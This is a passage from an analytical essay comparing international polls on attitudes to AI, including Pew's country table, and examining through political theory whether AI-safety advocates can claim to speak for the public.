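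Microsoft's involvement is a reason for caution, just as funding from safety advocates is for other polls. But it is a weak reason to doubt the contrast between countries. Any tilt in the questions towards positive answers should have raised the figures in the United States as well as in Vietnam, and Americans were still the most worried. Some of the other results were also unfavourable to AI. In the median country, only 36 per cent of AI-aware adults strongly trusted AI to give accurate information.

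Ipsos, whose survey Frey cites, found a similar contrast using different questions from Gallup's. In China, 85 per cent saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services, compared with 38 per cent in the United States. Google, which has the same commercial interest as Microsoft, also reported a gap, with 69 per cent in India and Mexico more excited than concerned, compared with 33 per cent in the United States. The gap in enthusiasm is probably real, but the claim that the world is overwhelmingly positive is more doubtful.

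### Is extinction a rich-country priority?

A critic could grant all of this and still object that governments have limited time and money for AI policy, so making one group's concern a global priority may push another group's problem down the list. In much of the world the most immediate problem is that people can't use AI at all. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimates that 27.5 per cent of working-age people in developed countries used a generative AI tool in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 per cent in developing countries. The gap had widened by 1.5 points since the second half of 2025. Microsoft attributes it to unequal access to the internet, digital skills and electricity.

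In Bangladesh, the obstacles are basic. Gallup found that 64 per cent of people there had never heard of AI and only 10 per cent had ever used it. Prothom Alo reports that more than four in ten households have no one who uses the internet.

Many young people who know about AI see it as a way to get ahead. In *What Will AI Do for Us?* (allAfrica, 2026), Anna Barford, Anthony Mugeere and Giulia Occhini report on their survey of young adults in ten countries in Africa and South Asia. Their respondents seemed generally more optimistic than young Westerners that AI could improve their work prospects and social lives. Barford and her colleagues write about opportunity and make no argument about extinction, but their findings help explain why a campaign that mostly describes AI as a threat might sound foreign to a 22-year-old in Kampala looking for her first job.

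Suppose an official in Malawi's health ministry accepts the advocates' forecast that AI might kill everyone. She can still object when ministers from richer countries devote an international summit to that possibility. Her clinics have unreliable electricity, foreign companies hold the data that any medical system for Malawi would need, and nobody at the summit has asked about either problem. She is complaining that other people have decided what counts as urgent.

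Advocates can reply that extinction would include Malawians. If the risk is as large as they believe, reducing it is in the official's interest whether or not other Malawians have heard of AI. But this is the claim about interests from the first section, and it doesn't justify saying that Malawians agree with the advocates.

The two agendas also conflict less than they appear to. A pause would leave existing tools in place. The obstacles Microsoft identifies are cables, training and power stations, and a country could keep working on all three during a pause. A long pause might still hurt poorer countries, for example by delaying cheaper systems or better ones in local languages. In the short run, though, the advocates and the official are competing mainly for political attention, and a summit can address both concerns.

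Some experts outside the West also worry about extinction. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. Two signatures prove little, but Frey cites broader evidence from the latest Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The median AI researcher surveyed put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe loss of control at 10 per cent, and researchers educated in Asia rated such risks higher than those educated in North America or Europe. The Asian-educated researchers are not a sample of the Asian public, and some may now work in California, but their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that only Westerners take the danger seriously.

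Husan Chahal, who studies AI risk at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told the New York Times that many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. "That doesn't necessarily mean they're unconcerned about catastrophic risks," she said, but those risks may be less prominent among their policy priorities. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam for the National University of Singapore, thought public concern was growing in Singapore as news spread of AI agents going rogue, while people in Vietnam were still mostly excited. Gallup finished its interviews in July, so its positive results for Singapore would not reflect any change since then.

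## The case that agreement in polls is not a mandate

Advocates can cite Politico's poll and their critics can cite Gallup's, and both sides may treat the results as permission to act on the public's behalf. A campaigner might tell legislators that the public wants a pause, while a technology executive might tell them that people in Vietnam want AI. But the respondents appointed neither of them. If agreeing with people doesn't give them authority to act for you, neither side can claim a mandate from these polls.

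Political theorists have argued for decades about what entitles someone to speak for others, mostly with politicians, charities and celebrities in mind. Much of what they say applies to AI campaigners too.

### What a 60 per cent majority establishes

Suppose a London campaign group with 15 staff and 9,000 donors commissions a survey of 2,000 British adults, and 60 per cent choose a pause in the development of more powerful AI. The group's director then tells a committee of MPs that she speaks for the British public.

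In the best case for Miriam, the pollster drew a probability sample and asked a fair question. The margin of error is then about 2 points, so she can say that roughly 58 to 62 per cent of British adults would choose a pause if a pollster asked them that question.

An election would rarely reveal this. The political theorist Montanaro notes in *Who Elected Oxfam?* that each voter has only one vote with which to judge everything in a party's platform. If a party promised a pause, lower taxes and a new railway, and then won, nobody could tell from the result how many people wanted the pause. Miriam's poll is better evidence of that.

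An election puts someone in office, and the next one can remove them. Their authority doesn't depend on majority support. Labour won the British general election of 2024 with about 34 per cent of the vote, and its ministers could then govern the whole country. An advocate whose position has 60 per cent support in a poll gains no power to govern.

The poll also doesn't show that people support everything Miriam's group wants. Suppose 60 per cent support a pause, and 60 per cent also support each of the group's other two policies, an international treaty and prison sentences for executives who break it. There could still be no respondent who supports all three, because the three groups of opponents, at 40 per cent each, could together include everyone. In practice many people would support all three, but Miriam can't tell how many from her result for a pause.

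### Choosing, resembling and acting for

Discussions of representation often start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that Pitkin separated several meanings of the word. A representative may hold a position that others have authorised, may resemble the people represented, or may act on their behalf. Each meaning sets a different test for Miriam.

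Authorisation is how someone gains the standing to act for others. It usually comes with accountability, which in an election means that voters can remove their representative. The 1,200 people who chose a pause were answering a question about AI. They didn't authorise Miriam to act for them, and many may never have heard of her group. If she starts campaigning next year to remove chatbots from schools, they can't dismiss her.

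The public has less control over an AI safety advocate than some other people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes seven ways of holding international organisations to account, which Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane set out in 2005. Several would also work on an advocate's campaign group. Funders can withhold money, courts can punish lawbreaking, and similar organisations can check the group's claims. Members of the public could damage its reputation, but only if enough of them knew and cared what it was doing.

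Miriam might answer that nobody needs to control her, because she already wants what the majority wants. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge makes a related argument about elected politicians, that voters can sometimes do better by choosing someone who shares their aims than by monitoring and punishing someone who doesn't. But in Mansbridge's account, voters still choose their representative, who owes them an explanation of what she has done, whereas Miriam's respondents only chose an answer on a questionnaire.

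A good poll sample resembles the population, but commissioning one doesn't make an advocacy group resemble it too. The group's staff may well be younger, better educated and more worried about extinction than the people they polled. This could matter even where staff and public agree on a policy. A poll by the public relations firm Edelman (2025) asked people whether those like them would benefit from generative AI or be left behind. In the UK, 71 per cent of people in the lowest income quarter expected to be left behind, compared with 38 per cent in the highest. A warehouse worker who wants a pause in AI development to protect her job and a philosophy graduate who wants one to prevent extinction could disagree about when to end it.

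Polls are most useful to Miriam on the last of Pitkin's tests, that representing people means "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". A survey is a reasonable way to find out what people want, which is a start on responsiveness. But if Miriam would campaign for a pause whether 60 per cent or 20 per cent supported it, she isn't responding to the public, even if most people happen to agree with her.

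Pitkin did not think representatives should simply copy the people they represent. She imagined attending a financial conference on behalf of a man who was hopeless with figures. He had not sent her there to make the wrong decision he would have made himself. An advocate who knows a lot about AI could take comfort from this, since it suggests that a representative may sometimes depart from majority opinion. But the man had chosen Pitkin to represent him, and people who agree with an advocate in a poll have not done that.

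### A claim that people can turn down

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that Pitkin concentrates on the representative and treats the people represented as already known. He thinks representation begins when someone makes a claim. A politician, a charity or a rock star describes a group of people, says what they need, and presents someone as their spokesperson. People make such claims in elections, but they also make them elsewhere all the time.

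On Saward's account, Miriam is making a claim that her group represents the British public. He distinguishes the public itself from the claim-maker's portrait of it, which is always selective. Miriam portrays a country that wants AI companies to stop. The 60 per cent figure gives this portrait some basis in fact, but she chose which question to ask and which answer to tell the MPs. Such choices leave room for very different portraits. Bitkom's survey, for example, could be used to portray Germany accurately as either anxious or hopeful.

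People may not recognise themselves in an advocate's description of them. Saward calls their response "reading back", and gives as an example the retort "who are you to tell me what I want?" He also cites Michael Howard, the Conservative leader at the 2005 British election, who described voters as deeply concerned about immigration, a description the result did not support. Voters could reject Howard's description at the ballot box, but Miriam's respondents have no similar opportunity, and most won't know that she has described them to anyone.

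In his later *Making Representations*, Saward argues that a claim gains democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency accepts it under suitable conditions. He insists that theorists and other observers can't accept it on the constituency's behalf. By the same reasoning, a pollster can't infer acceptance from an answer to a different question. The 1,200 people who wanted a pause have neither accepted nor rejected Miriam as their representative, because nobody has asked them.

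Miriam's donors have accepted her, in the sense that they pay for her work. Montanaro distinguishes the people an organisation claims to represent from those who can authorise it and hold it to account. Her example is Bono, who claimed to represent Africans suffering from poverty and disease, but sought authorisation from the more than 7 million members of ONE, the organisation he co-founded. If most of those members are not the Africans he speaks for, his campaign might still help Africans, but not in a recognisably democratic way. Miriam claims to represent the British public but answers to 9,000 donors. Her poll shows that many in the public agree with the donors about a pause, but it gives the public none of the donors' influence. If the donors later demand a permanent ban that the public doesn't want, Miriam will have to choose between the public and the donors who pay her salary.

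The poll may do more to change how MPs see Miriam. Montanaro argues that people become representatives in practice when decision-makers treat them as such, whatever their qualifications. For example, leaders of the G8 countries met Bono, and the World Bank included Oxfam in talks on debt relief. A committee impressed by a high percentage could treat Miriam as the voice of the public, even though the public had no part in it. Saward warns that people who speak for a group can end up silencing it. MPs who believe they have already heard from the public may not look for anyone else.

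In *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, Montanaro thinks such representatives can help people whom elections leave out. She appeals to the principle that people whom a collective decision may affect should have some say in it. This may be the best argument for treating AI advocates as representatives. For example, a nurse in Malawi has no vote for the US Congress, although its decisions about AI companies could affect her. An advocacy group might make her interests visible in Washington, but it would need to find out what she wants and give her some way to object when it misrepresents her, and a survey of British adults would do neither.

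### Whom people trust to speak about AI

The missing question, which a pollster could ask directly, is whether a named organisation speaks for the respondent. Edelman's AI poll came fairly close by asking 5,000 people online in Brazil, China, Germany, the UK and the US whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI.

In the United States, 78 per cent trusted "someone like me", and a similar share trusted friends and family. Edelman reports that fewer people trusted experts, chief executives and government leaders. According to Fortune (2025), people on average trusted "someone like me" about twice as much as a chief executive or a government leader. Many people in the countries surveyed also doubted that business leaders would tell the full truth about AI.

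This is discouraging for most of those who now speak publicly about AI, including the experts who sign open letters. Scientists may have an advantage over company staff, however. Fortune (2024) reports that an earlier Edelman survey about trust and innovation found a trust rating of 74 per cent for scientists and 66 per cent for companies' technical experts. If the same gap exists for AI, academics such as Geoffrey Hinton should be trusted slightly more than the laboratory employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". But the gap is only 8 points, and the question was not about AI.

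None of these comparisons includes campaign groups, and all of them concern honesty. Politico's question about whether laboratory staff believe their own warnings has the same limitation. People may trust someone to tell the truth and still want to make their own decisions, as a patient may with a surgeon. The high rating for "someone like me" might mean that people would rather speak for themselves, but it could just as easily reflect a general distrust of important people.

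Suppose a pollster described Miriam's group, offered some alternatives, including "nobody", and found that 60 per cent accepted the group as their voice on AI. On Saward's account this would be relevant evidence, because the people Miriam claims to represent would at last have responded to her claim. The evidence would be stronger if they had known about the group for some time and had heard from its opponents. On a strict view of authorisation it would still not be enough, since the 60 per cent would have no means of removing her. The theorists disagree about what such a survey would add, but it would add more than another poll about a pause.

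### Do advocates need a mandate?

Miriam can reply that she never needed a mandate, just as the woman who smelled gas didn't need her neighbours' votes to warn them. She offers warnings and proposals, and the MPs, who do have a mandate, can ignore her. A 60 per cent majority for a pause also shows that critics are wrong if they dismiss it as a fringe idea, whether or not anyone appointed Miriam.

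This is a good reply, and it covers most of what advocates do, but it requires Miriam to stop saying she speaks for the British public. It also leaves open whether she uses her influence fairly.

In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, Rubenstein (2014) thinks critics of international charities and campaign groups should ask how these groups use their power to shape what governments do, instead of whether they represent people well. The groups rarely claim to represent anyone. In one survey she cites, fewer than 10 per cent claimed to speak for people or organisations in the global South. A group accused of representing people badly can therefore answer that it was only giving its expert opinion.

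Rubenstein's main example is a section of the 2010 US Dodd-Frank Act on minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo. It required companies to show that the minerals in their products either had not come from Congo or had not contributed to the conflict there. Two campaign groups, ENOUGH in the US and Global Witness in the UK, helped write it. Critics warned that mining companies would leave and tens of thousands of Congolese miners would lose their jobs. Rubenstein concludes that this largely happened, although ENOUGH disputes it. She also writes that the two groups influenced who spoke at an official roundtable on the rules, but ENOUGH denies having been involved.

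If 60 per cent of Americans had supported the section, their support would not have helped a miner who lost his job. Rubenstein argues that even if the policy had worked, the groups would have misused their power by displacing Congolese people with a better claim to speak. Congress might have learned something useful from a poll of Congolese miners, but the poll would not have given the policy's Congolese critics a part in the decision.

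She thinks Oxfam did better in Ghana, where in 2011 it and three Ghanaian organisations published a report accusing the national health insurance scheme of overstating its coverage. Nobody had elected Oxfam there either, but its critics could answer back, which kept its influence in check. The Ghanaian authorities attacked the report, then later changed how they counted the people covered.

Following Rubenstein's approach, we would look at whether Miriam's group drafts the bill, who else gives evidence, and whether people harmed by a pause can challenge her. The approach fits AI advocates imperfectly. Rubenstein writes about groups, mostly based in rich Western countries, that work on poverty, injustice and violent conflict, and she only suspects that some of her arguments extend further. ENOUGH's staff were not going to lose jobs in a Congolese mine, whereas Miriam believes that AI could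 kill her too. Still, a pause would not affect everyone equally. If it delayed a cheap diagnostic tool for rural clinics, it would harm their patients but hardly affect her.

Montanaro would be reluctant to let Miriam give up the title of representative so easily. She worries that groups which don't count as representatives will owe duties only to their members and donors. Rubenstein replies, in effect, that groups can escape the duties of a representative just by denying that they represent anyone. She adds that a group which accepts the title may try to represent people as well as it can when it should make way for someone better placed. The two disagree about the label, but both want the people affected to be able to object. A survey gives those people much less than that, because they can only answer the sponsor's question.

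Rubenstein worries less about democratic authorisation when a group presses politicians to do what voters have already authorised. So if a governing party had promised a pause in its manifesto, Miriam could hold ministers to it without claiming any authority of her own.

Miriam also has to decide how she would respond to a bad poll. Suppose support for a pause falls from 60 to 40 per cent next year. She could rightly say that the danger doesn't depend on public opinion, but that was also true when most people agreed with her. If she told MPs that majority support was a reason to impose a pause, she must now admit that they have a reason not to. If she cited the poll only to show that her view wasn't fringe, she can go on warning people as before, because a view held by 40 per cent of the public still isn't fringe.

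The Future of Life Institute has partly committed itself to accepting public opinion even if it favors building superintelligence, because clear public support would satisfy one of its two conditions for lifting the prohibition. Likewise, an executive who cites Vietnamese enthusiasm as a reason not to pause has to give some weight to American worry. Advocates who claim to report what humanity thinks must include the answers from Vietnam and Nigeria, even if they don't like them.

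## How Western, Asian, African and Latin American publics differ

The Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions, has asked people in more than 20 countries the same question about AI two years running. The results partly support the claim that worry about AI is mainly Western. People in middle-income countries are less worried than people in high-income ones, but they are hardly any more enthusiastic.

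### Less worried, but no more excited

Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. The countries included Sweden, Singapore, Bangladesh and Ghana, but not China. The American figures come from separate surveys, and the relevant one reached 3,488 adults in late June.

Pew asked people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. They could say they were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, 2025). Across the 37 countries, a median of 37 per cent were more concerned than excited, and a median of 41 per cent felt both equally.

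Pew Research Center also compared 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones, using the World Bank's classification. It left out the West Bank and East Jerusalem for lack of economic data. A median of 40 per cent of people were mainly concerned about AI in the high-income countries, compared with 31 per cent in the middle-income ones. The median shares who were mainly excited were 14 and 13 per cent.

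The nine-point difference in concern isn't matched by a difference in excitement. Where fewer people are mainly concerned, more tend to have mixed feelings or give no answer. This weakens critics' claim that most of the world looks forward to AI while a few rich countries worry. It also gives advocates little support, because in the typical middle-income country more than two-thirds of adults did not say they were mainly concerned.

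The Gallup results that Chalfant reported look far more positive than Pew's, which showed only one country, Israel, where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. The two pollsters chose different sets of countries, but the difference in their questions probably matters more. Unlike Gallup, Pew asked everyone, including people who had never heard of AI, and made them weigh excitement against concern. Gallup would count someone who is curious about AI and also rather afraid of it as positive, but that person might well tell Pew they are more concerned than excited.

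Pew's income groups also don't match the division between the West and everyone else, since Chile, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all count as high-income. The median for concern across the 37 countries was 37 per cent, so at least 19 countries reached that level. Only 13 of the 37 are Western, so at least six of the countries that reached it are outside the West.

### The 2025 results by country

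Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports results from nationally representative samples in 25 countries. It draws on interviews with 28,333 adults between January and April 2025 and on two American surveys. The medians were 34 per cent mainly concerned, 42 per cent equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent mainly excited.

The figures in the table are percentages of all adults. The last column is 100 minus the other columns, so rounding may have shifted it by about a point.

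| Region | Country | Mainly concerned | Both equally | Mainly excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking West | United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| | Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 0 |
| | Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | 1 |
| | United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 |
| Continental Europe | Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 1 |
| | Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 4 |
| | Spain | 39 | 38 | 19 | 4 |
| | Poland | 37 | 42 | 15 | 6 |
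| | France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 1 |
| | Netherlands | 34 | 48 | 16 | 2 |
| | Hungary | 33 | 47 | 18 | 2 |
| | Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 2 |
| | Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 |
| Latin America | Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| | Argentina | 39 | 41 | 13 | 7 |
| | Mexico | 35 | 47 | 13 | 5 |
| Asia | Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 |
| | Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
| | India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| | South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |
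| Africa | Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 9 |
| | South Africa | 30 | 42 | 18 | 10 |
| | Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Middle East | Turkey | 26 | 35 | 19 | 20 |
| | Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 |

Both sides could accurately cite these figures in their favour. In all 25 countries, most people were at least as concerned as they were excited. The share was 55 per cent even in Israel, and an advocate could present that as a worldwide majority. But in 21 of the 25, all except the United States, Italy, Greece and Brazil, most people were also at least as excited as they were concerned. Both majorities include the people who felt equally concerned and excited, who haven't taken a side.

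Concern was higher in the West, with a median of 39 per cent across the 13 Western countries compared with 29 per cent across the other 12. But the English-speaking countries account for much of the difference. Their median was 47 per cent, while continental Europe's was 35 per cent, below the 39 per cent for the three Latin American countries.

Excluding people who gave no answer also narrows the gap. About a quarter of Indians and a fifth of Nigerians and Turks did not answer, whereas nearly everyone in France and Germany did. Among those who answered, the median was 40 per cent in Western countries and 33 per cent elsewhere. Continental Europe, at 35 per cent, barely differed from the countries outside the West.

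Both ways of counting can be justified. Someone who has never heard of AI isn't worried about it, so the original figures give the better estimate of how many people are worried. But a critic who wants to show that Nigerians have considered AI and feel relaxed about it should use the figures for people with a view. About 30 per cent of Nigerians with a view were mainly concerned.

Pew also interviewed people by telephone or online in every Western country, Japan and South Korea, and face to face everywhere else. This difference can't explain much of the pattern. Some people may be more polite about a new technology when they speak to an interviewer in person, but Brazilians did so and were among the most concerned, while South Koreans answered by telephone and were the least concerned.

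### The division within the West

YouGov found a similar split among Western countries when it polled nine of them in August 2025. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 25 to 28 per cent of people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, and 31 to 36 per cent expected the reverse. In Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, 14 to 27 per cent expected more drawbacks than benefits. Spaniards were the most hopeful, with 49 per cent expecting more benefits.

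YouGov also asked about AI's effects so far in 17 areas of life, and people in the English-speaking countries tended to be more negative about all of them. The gap was particularly wide on creative culture, where the net score (positive minus negative answers) was −25 in Britain and +30 in Spain. On job security, it was −56 in Britain and +10 in Spain. People in every country surveyed were positive about AI's effects on healthcare.

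Italy is harder to classify. In Pew's survey, Italians were as concerned as Americans, but in YouGov's they were among the more positive publics, and slightly more of them called AI's effect on job security good than called it bad. The pollsters may have reached different groups of Italians. The same person could also think AI has done more good than harm so far and feel uneasy about seeing more of it.

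The Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual survey that covered 32 countries in 2026, measures excitement and nervousness separately. On average, 51 per cent said that products and services using AI made them excited, and 50 per cent said these made them nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 29 per cent in Britain were excited, down eight points in a year, and 62 per cent were nervous. Ipsos places Britain in a more anxious English-speaking group with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand.

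Three pollsters asking different questions have found English-speaking Western publics unusually wary, although Britain is closer to the middle in Pew's figures. The pollsters haven't established why. Alarm might spread between these countries through shared films, news and a debate about AI that takes place largely in California, but many people in India, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa also read English, and concern there is well below the American level.

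Some of continental Europe is catching up. Pew Research Center found that between 2025 and 2026 the share of people mainly concerned about AI rose by nine points in Sweden, eight in Poland, seven in the Netherlands and six in Hungary. The only other rise Pew listed was four points in Australia. If concern stayed level in the rest of continental Europe, the continental median would now be about 40 per cent, well above the 2025 figure.

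A country's attitude to AI can change quickly, as Sweden's did. In 2025 Sweden looked like one of the countries most at ease with AI, with 22 per cent of people mainly excited about it. Only Israel had a higher share, and only South Korea had the same share. A year later about 40 per cent of Swedes were mainly concerned, the same as the median for high-income countries. Americans had been worried for longer, and their views changed less over the same year. Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of Americans were mainly concerned in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021.

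### Latin America

Worry about AI is as common in some Latin American countries as in Western ones, most clearly in Brazil. In 2025, 48 per cent of Brazilians were mainly concerned and only 10 per cent mainly excited, almost the same as in the United States. The share mainly concerned was 39 per cent in Argentina, the same as in the UK and Spain, and 35 per cent in Mexico, the same as in France.

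Yet Gallup found more optimists than pessimists in Brazil and Mexico. This is compatible with Pew's result, because someone can expect AI to be useful overall and still dread parts of it. A nurse in Recife, for example, might think AI will help her hospital diagnose patients faster but be more concerned than excited about the spread of chatbots in her children's lives. She would count as an optimist in Gallup's survey and as mainly concerned in Pew's.

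Young Brazilians also became more concerned between 2025 and 2026, although older Brazilians were still more likely to be worried. Pew's later survey added Chile, Colombia and Peru, which makes its coverage of South America fairly good. Neither survey covered Central America or the Caribbean. In 2025, concern was about as common in Brazil and Argentina as in European countries such as France.

### Africa

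People in the African countries are a little less worried than those in the Latin American ones. In 2025, 31 per cent of Kenyans, 30 per cent of South Africans and 24 per cent of Nigerians were mainly concerned. Leaving out people who gave no answer raises these figures to between 30 and 34 per cent. Kenyans who gave an answer were about as likely to be mainly concerned as Hungarians or the Dutch.

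In the three African countries, between 17 and 20 per cent of respondents were excited about AI, slightly more than in most Western countries but similar to the shares in Sweden and Spain. These results offer little evidence that Africans are either impatient for AI or alarmed by it.

These surveys are also weak evidence about a continent of more than 50 countries. Pew added Ghana in 2026, but all four countries have English as an official language and none is among the world's poorest. Gallup's negative results for Egypt and Malawi suggest that a wider selection of countries might give different results, but it could move the African figures in either direction.

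### South and South-East Asia

Asia, particularly South-East Asia, seems to be the region most enthusiastic about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, draws on several large surveys and describes South-East Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), more than 80 per cent of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years.

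The last figure measures how much change people expect from AI more than how they feel about it, since a profound change can be a bad one. Pew's results for Indonesia are also much less enthusiastic. In 2025, 49 per cent of Indonesians were equally excited and concerned, 32 per cent were mainly concerned, and only 14 per cent were mainly excited, a smaller share than in Germany.

The survey results may differ partly because different kinds of people answered. Pew sent interviewers to people's homes in Indonesia. Ipsos, whose AI Monitor is one of the sources for Stanford's review, relies mainly on online respondents, who tend to be more educated and urban than the population as a whole. Pew found that people with more education and those who are online almost constantly tend to be keener on AI. An Ipsos sample could therefore reflect the views of office workers in Jakarta much better than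 those of villagers in Sulawesi.

India's low figure for concern, 19 per cent, needs the same care as Nigeria's because it is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who gave no answer. Among Indians who answered, about 53 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and slightly more were mainly concerned (26 per cent) than mainly excited (22 per cent). They were still less worried than people in almost every Western country, so non-response alone doesn't explain the difference.

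### East Asia

South Koreans were the least concerned of the 25 publics in 2025, at 16 per cent. Search Engine Journal's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* gives 18 per cent for 2026, when 21 per cent were mainly excited. Pew nonetheless calls Israel the only country where excitement leads, presumably because South Korea's three-point difference could easily be chance.

South Koreans were more ambivalent than enthusiastic about AI. In both years 61 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and in 2026 they were also among the people most likely to expect AI to reduce jobs and increase inequality. They seem to expect considerable harm from AI without being mainly worried about it. Japanese people were similar in 2025, when 55 per cent were equally concerned and excited and 28 per cent were mainly concerned, although concern has since risen among the young.

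People in China were overwhelmingly positive about AI in both the Ipsos and Gallup surveys, and Ipsos found the Japanese far less so. Without Pew's question, we can't tell how many Chinese respondents are also concerned. Some may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes, but that effect would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap with Japan.

Japan, South Korea and China should therefore not be lumped together as a single optimistic East Asia.

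### Wealth and awareness

National income seems to explain only part of these differences. Concern is higher in Pew's high-income group, but Pew also reports that GDP per head is much less closely related to concern and excitement than to expectations about jobs or inequality. For example, Brazil is much poorer than South Korea, but in 2025 the share of people who were mainly concerned was three times as high in Brazil.

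Within countries, the relationship tends to run the other way. Pew found that people with lower household incomes and less education are more likely to be concerned. Since richer people seem calmer, if wealth raises concern, it must do so through something about living in a rich country, such as the kinds of jobs found there.

In many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more optimistic about it. Among Germans in 2026, 26 per cent of those who had heard a lot were mainly concerned, compared with 41 per cent of those who had heard little or nothing. But people in high-income countries are more concerned than people in middle-income ones, even though they have generally heard more about AI, so telling people more about it may not reduce their concern.

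Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 figures, the correlation between the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI and the share who were mainly concerned about it is about 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few countries, a correlation that size could be chance. Excluding people who gave no answer lowers it to about 0.23, since some of the publics that know least about AI also had the most people without a view.

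Differences in awareness of AI explain little of the difference in worry between countries, even if they help explain why some Germans worry more than others. In 2025, for example, 53 per cent of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with 21 per cent of South Koreans, but neither public was especially concerned.

### Age

Many middle-income countries have young populations, and young people tend to be more enthusiastic about AI. In Israel, for instance, 46 per cent of adults under 35 were mainly excited about AI in 2025, compared with 15 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Nigerians may therefore be less worried than Italians because they are younger on average.

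Age probably has too small an effect to explain the gap in concern about AI between high-income and middle-income countries. In Sweden in 2025, 24 per cent of adults under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 36 per cent of those aged 50 and over. If a fifth of all Swedish adults moved from the older group to the younger one and adopted its opinions, the national figure would fall by only about 2.4 points (a fifth of 12). The gap between Pew's high-income and middle-income medians in 2026 was nine points. Japan also has one of the oldest populations in the world, yet its public was less worried than those of much younger countries such as Kenya and Brazil.

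The age gap is disappearing in some places, too. In 2026 older people were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI in only 15 of the countries Pew Research Center polled. Pew's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that concern among Americans aged 18 to 34 rose from 40 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent, level with Americans aged 50 and over. Among Swedes of the same age, it rose from 24 to 45 per cent in a single year.

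The Swedish change is also hard to explain by national wealth or political culture, neither of which changed greatly between the two surveys. Pew's figures don't show what alarmed young Swedes, but it was probably something that can change quickly, such as the news, the job market for graduates or their own experience with AI tools. If so, young people in Nairobi or Manila could change their minds just as quickly.

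### Jobs and economic growth

Carl Benedikt Frey's explanation is that AI threatens expensive professionals in rich countries and offers missing expertise elsewhere. If he is right, countries that worry more about work should also worry more about AI. This pattern appears in Australia, Canada, Greece, Italy, Poland and the United States, where general concern about AI is high and many people expect job losses and rising inequality. Many South Koreans expect the same effects, but their general concern is not high.

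British attitudes fit Frey's account only if people are worried about jobs other than their own. In the Ipsos survey, 56 per cent of Britons thought AI would make the job market worse, but only 22 per cent expected it to replace them in their own job within five years, compared with an average of 35 per cent across the 32 countries. YouGov also found that at least two-thirds of workers in each of the nine countries it surveyed were not worried about AI's impact on their current job.

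Frey could reply that people judge a technology by what they think it will do to their country or their children. That is reasonable and would fit Gallup's finding that worried Westerners are gloomier about their country than about their own lives. But it makes his account harder to test, because the people who are worried need not be the ones whose salaries AI threatens.

Expectations of economic growth may also help explain why publics differ. GZERO Media, discussing Public First's survey of 15 countries, writes that optimism about AI often goes with the expectation that it will drive economic growth and widen access to opportunities. In Britain, where excitement is low, 18 per cent thought AI would improve the national economy over the next three to five years.

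The link between expecting AI to make the country richer and being optimistic about AI explains less than it seems to, because the expectation is itself a form of optimism. It doesn't explain why an Indonesian expects growth from AI and a Briton doesn't. Past growth might explain the difference, but Frey's examples of Argentina and South Africa count against that.

### Trust in governments

There is better evidence that attitudes to AI are linked to trust in regulation. In 2025 Pew found that people who were more enthusiastic about AI generally had more trust in their own country to regulate it effectively. Among the countries Pew singles out, 89 per cent of people in India, 74 per cent in Indonesia and 72 per cent in Israel trusted their country to regulate AI, and none of these publics was especially concerned about it. In Greece, 47 per cent were mainly concerned about AI and only 22 per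 cent trusted their country to regulate it. Stanford's review similarly finds that South-East Asians are both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

Trust in the government to regulate AI could plausibly reduce concern, because people who believe somebody competent is in charge have less reason to worry. But low concern could also increase trust, since someone who sees nothing dangerous about AI will probably think it is easy to regulate and say that the government can manage. Or both answers may reflect satisfaction with the people in power, since Pew found that trust in many countries varied with support for the governing parties.

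The United States provides a partial test of whether trust in regulation reduces concern about AI. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. If trust strongly reduced concern, Republicans should have been less concerned, but the two groups were about equally concerned that June. Republicans might have been more concerned than Democrats if they had trusted the government less, but nothing in Pew's figures suggests this.

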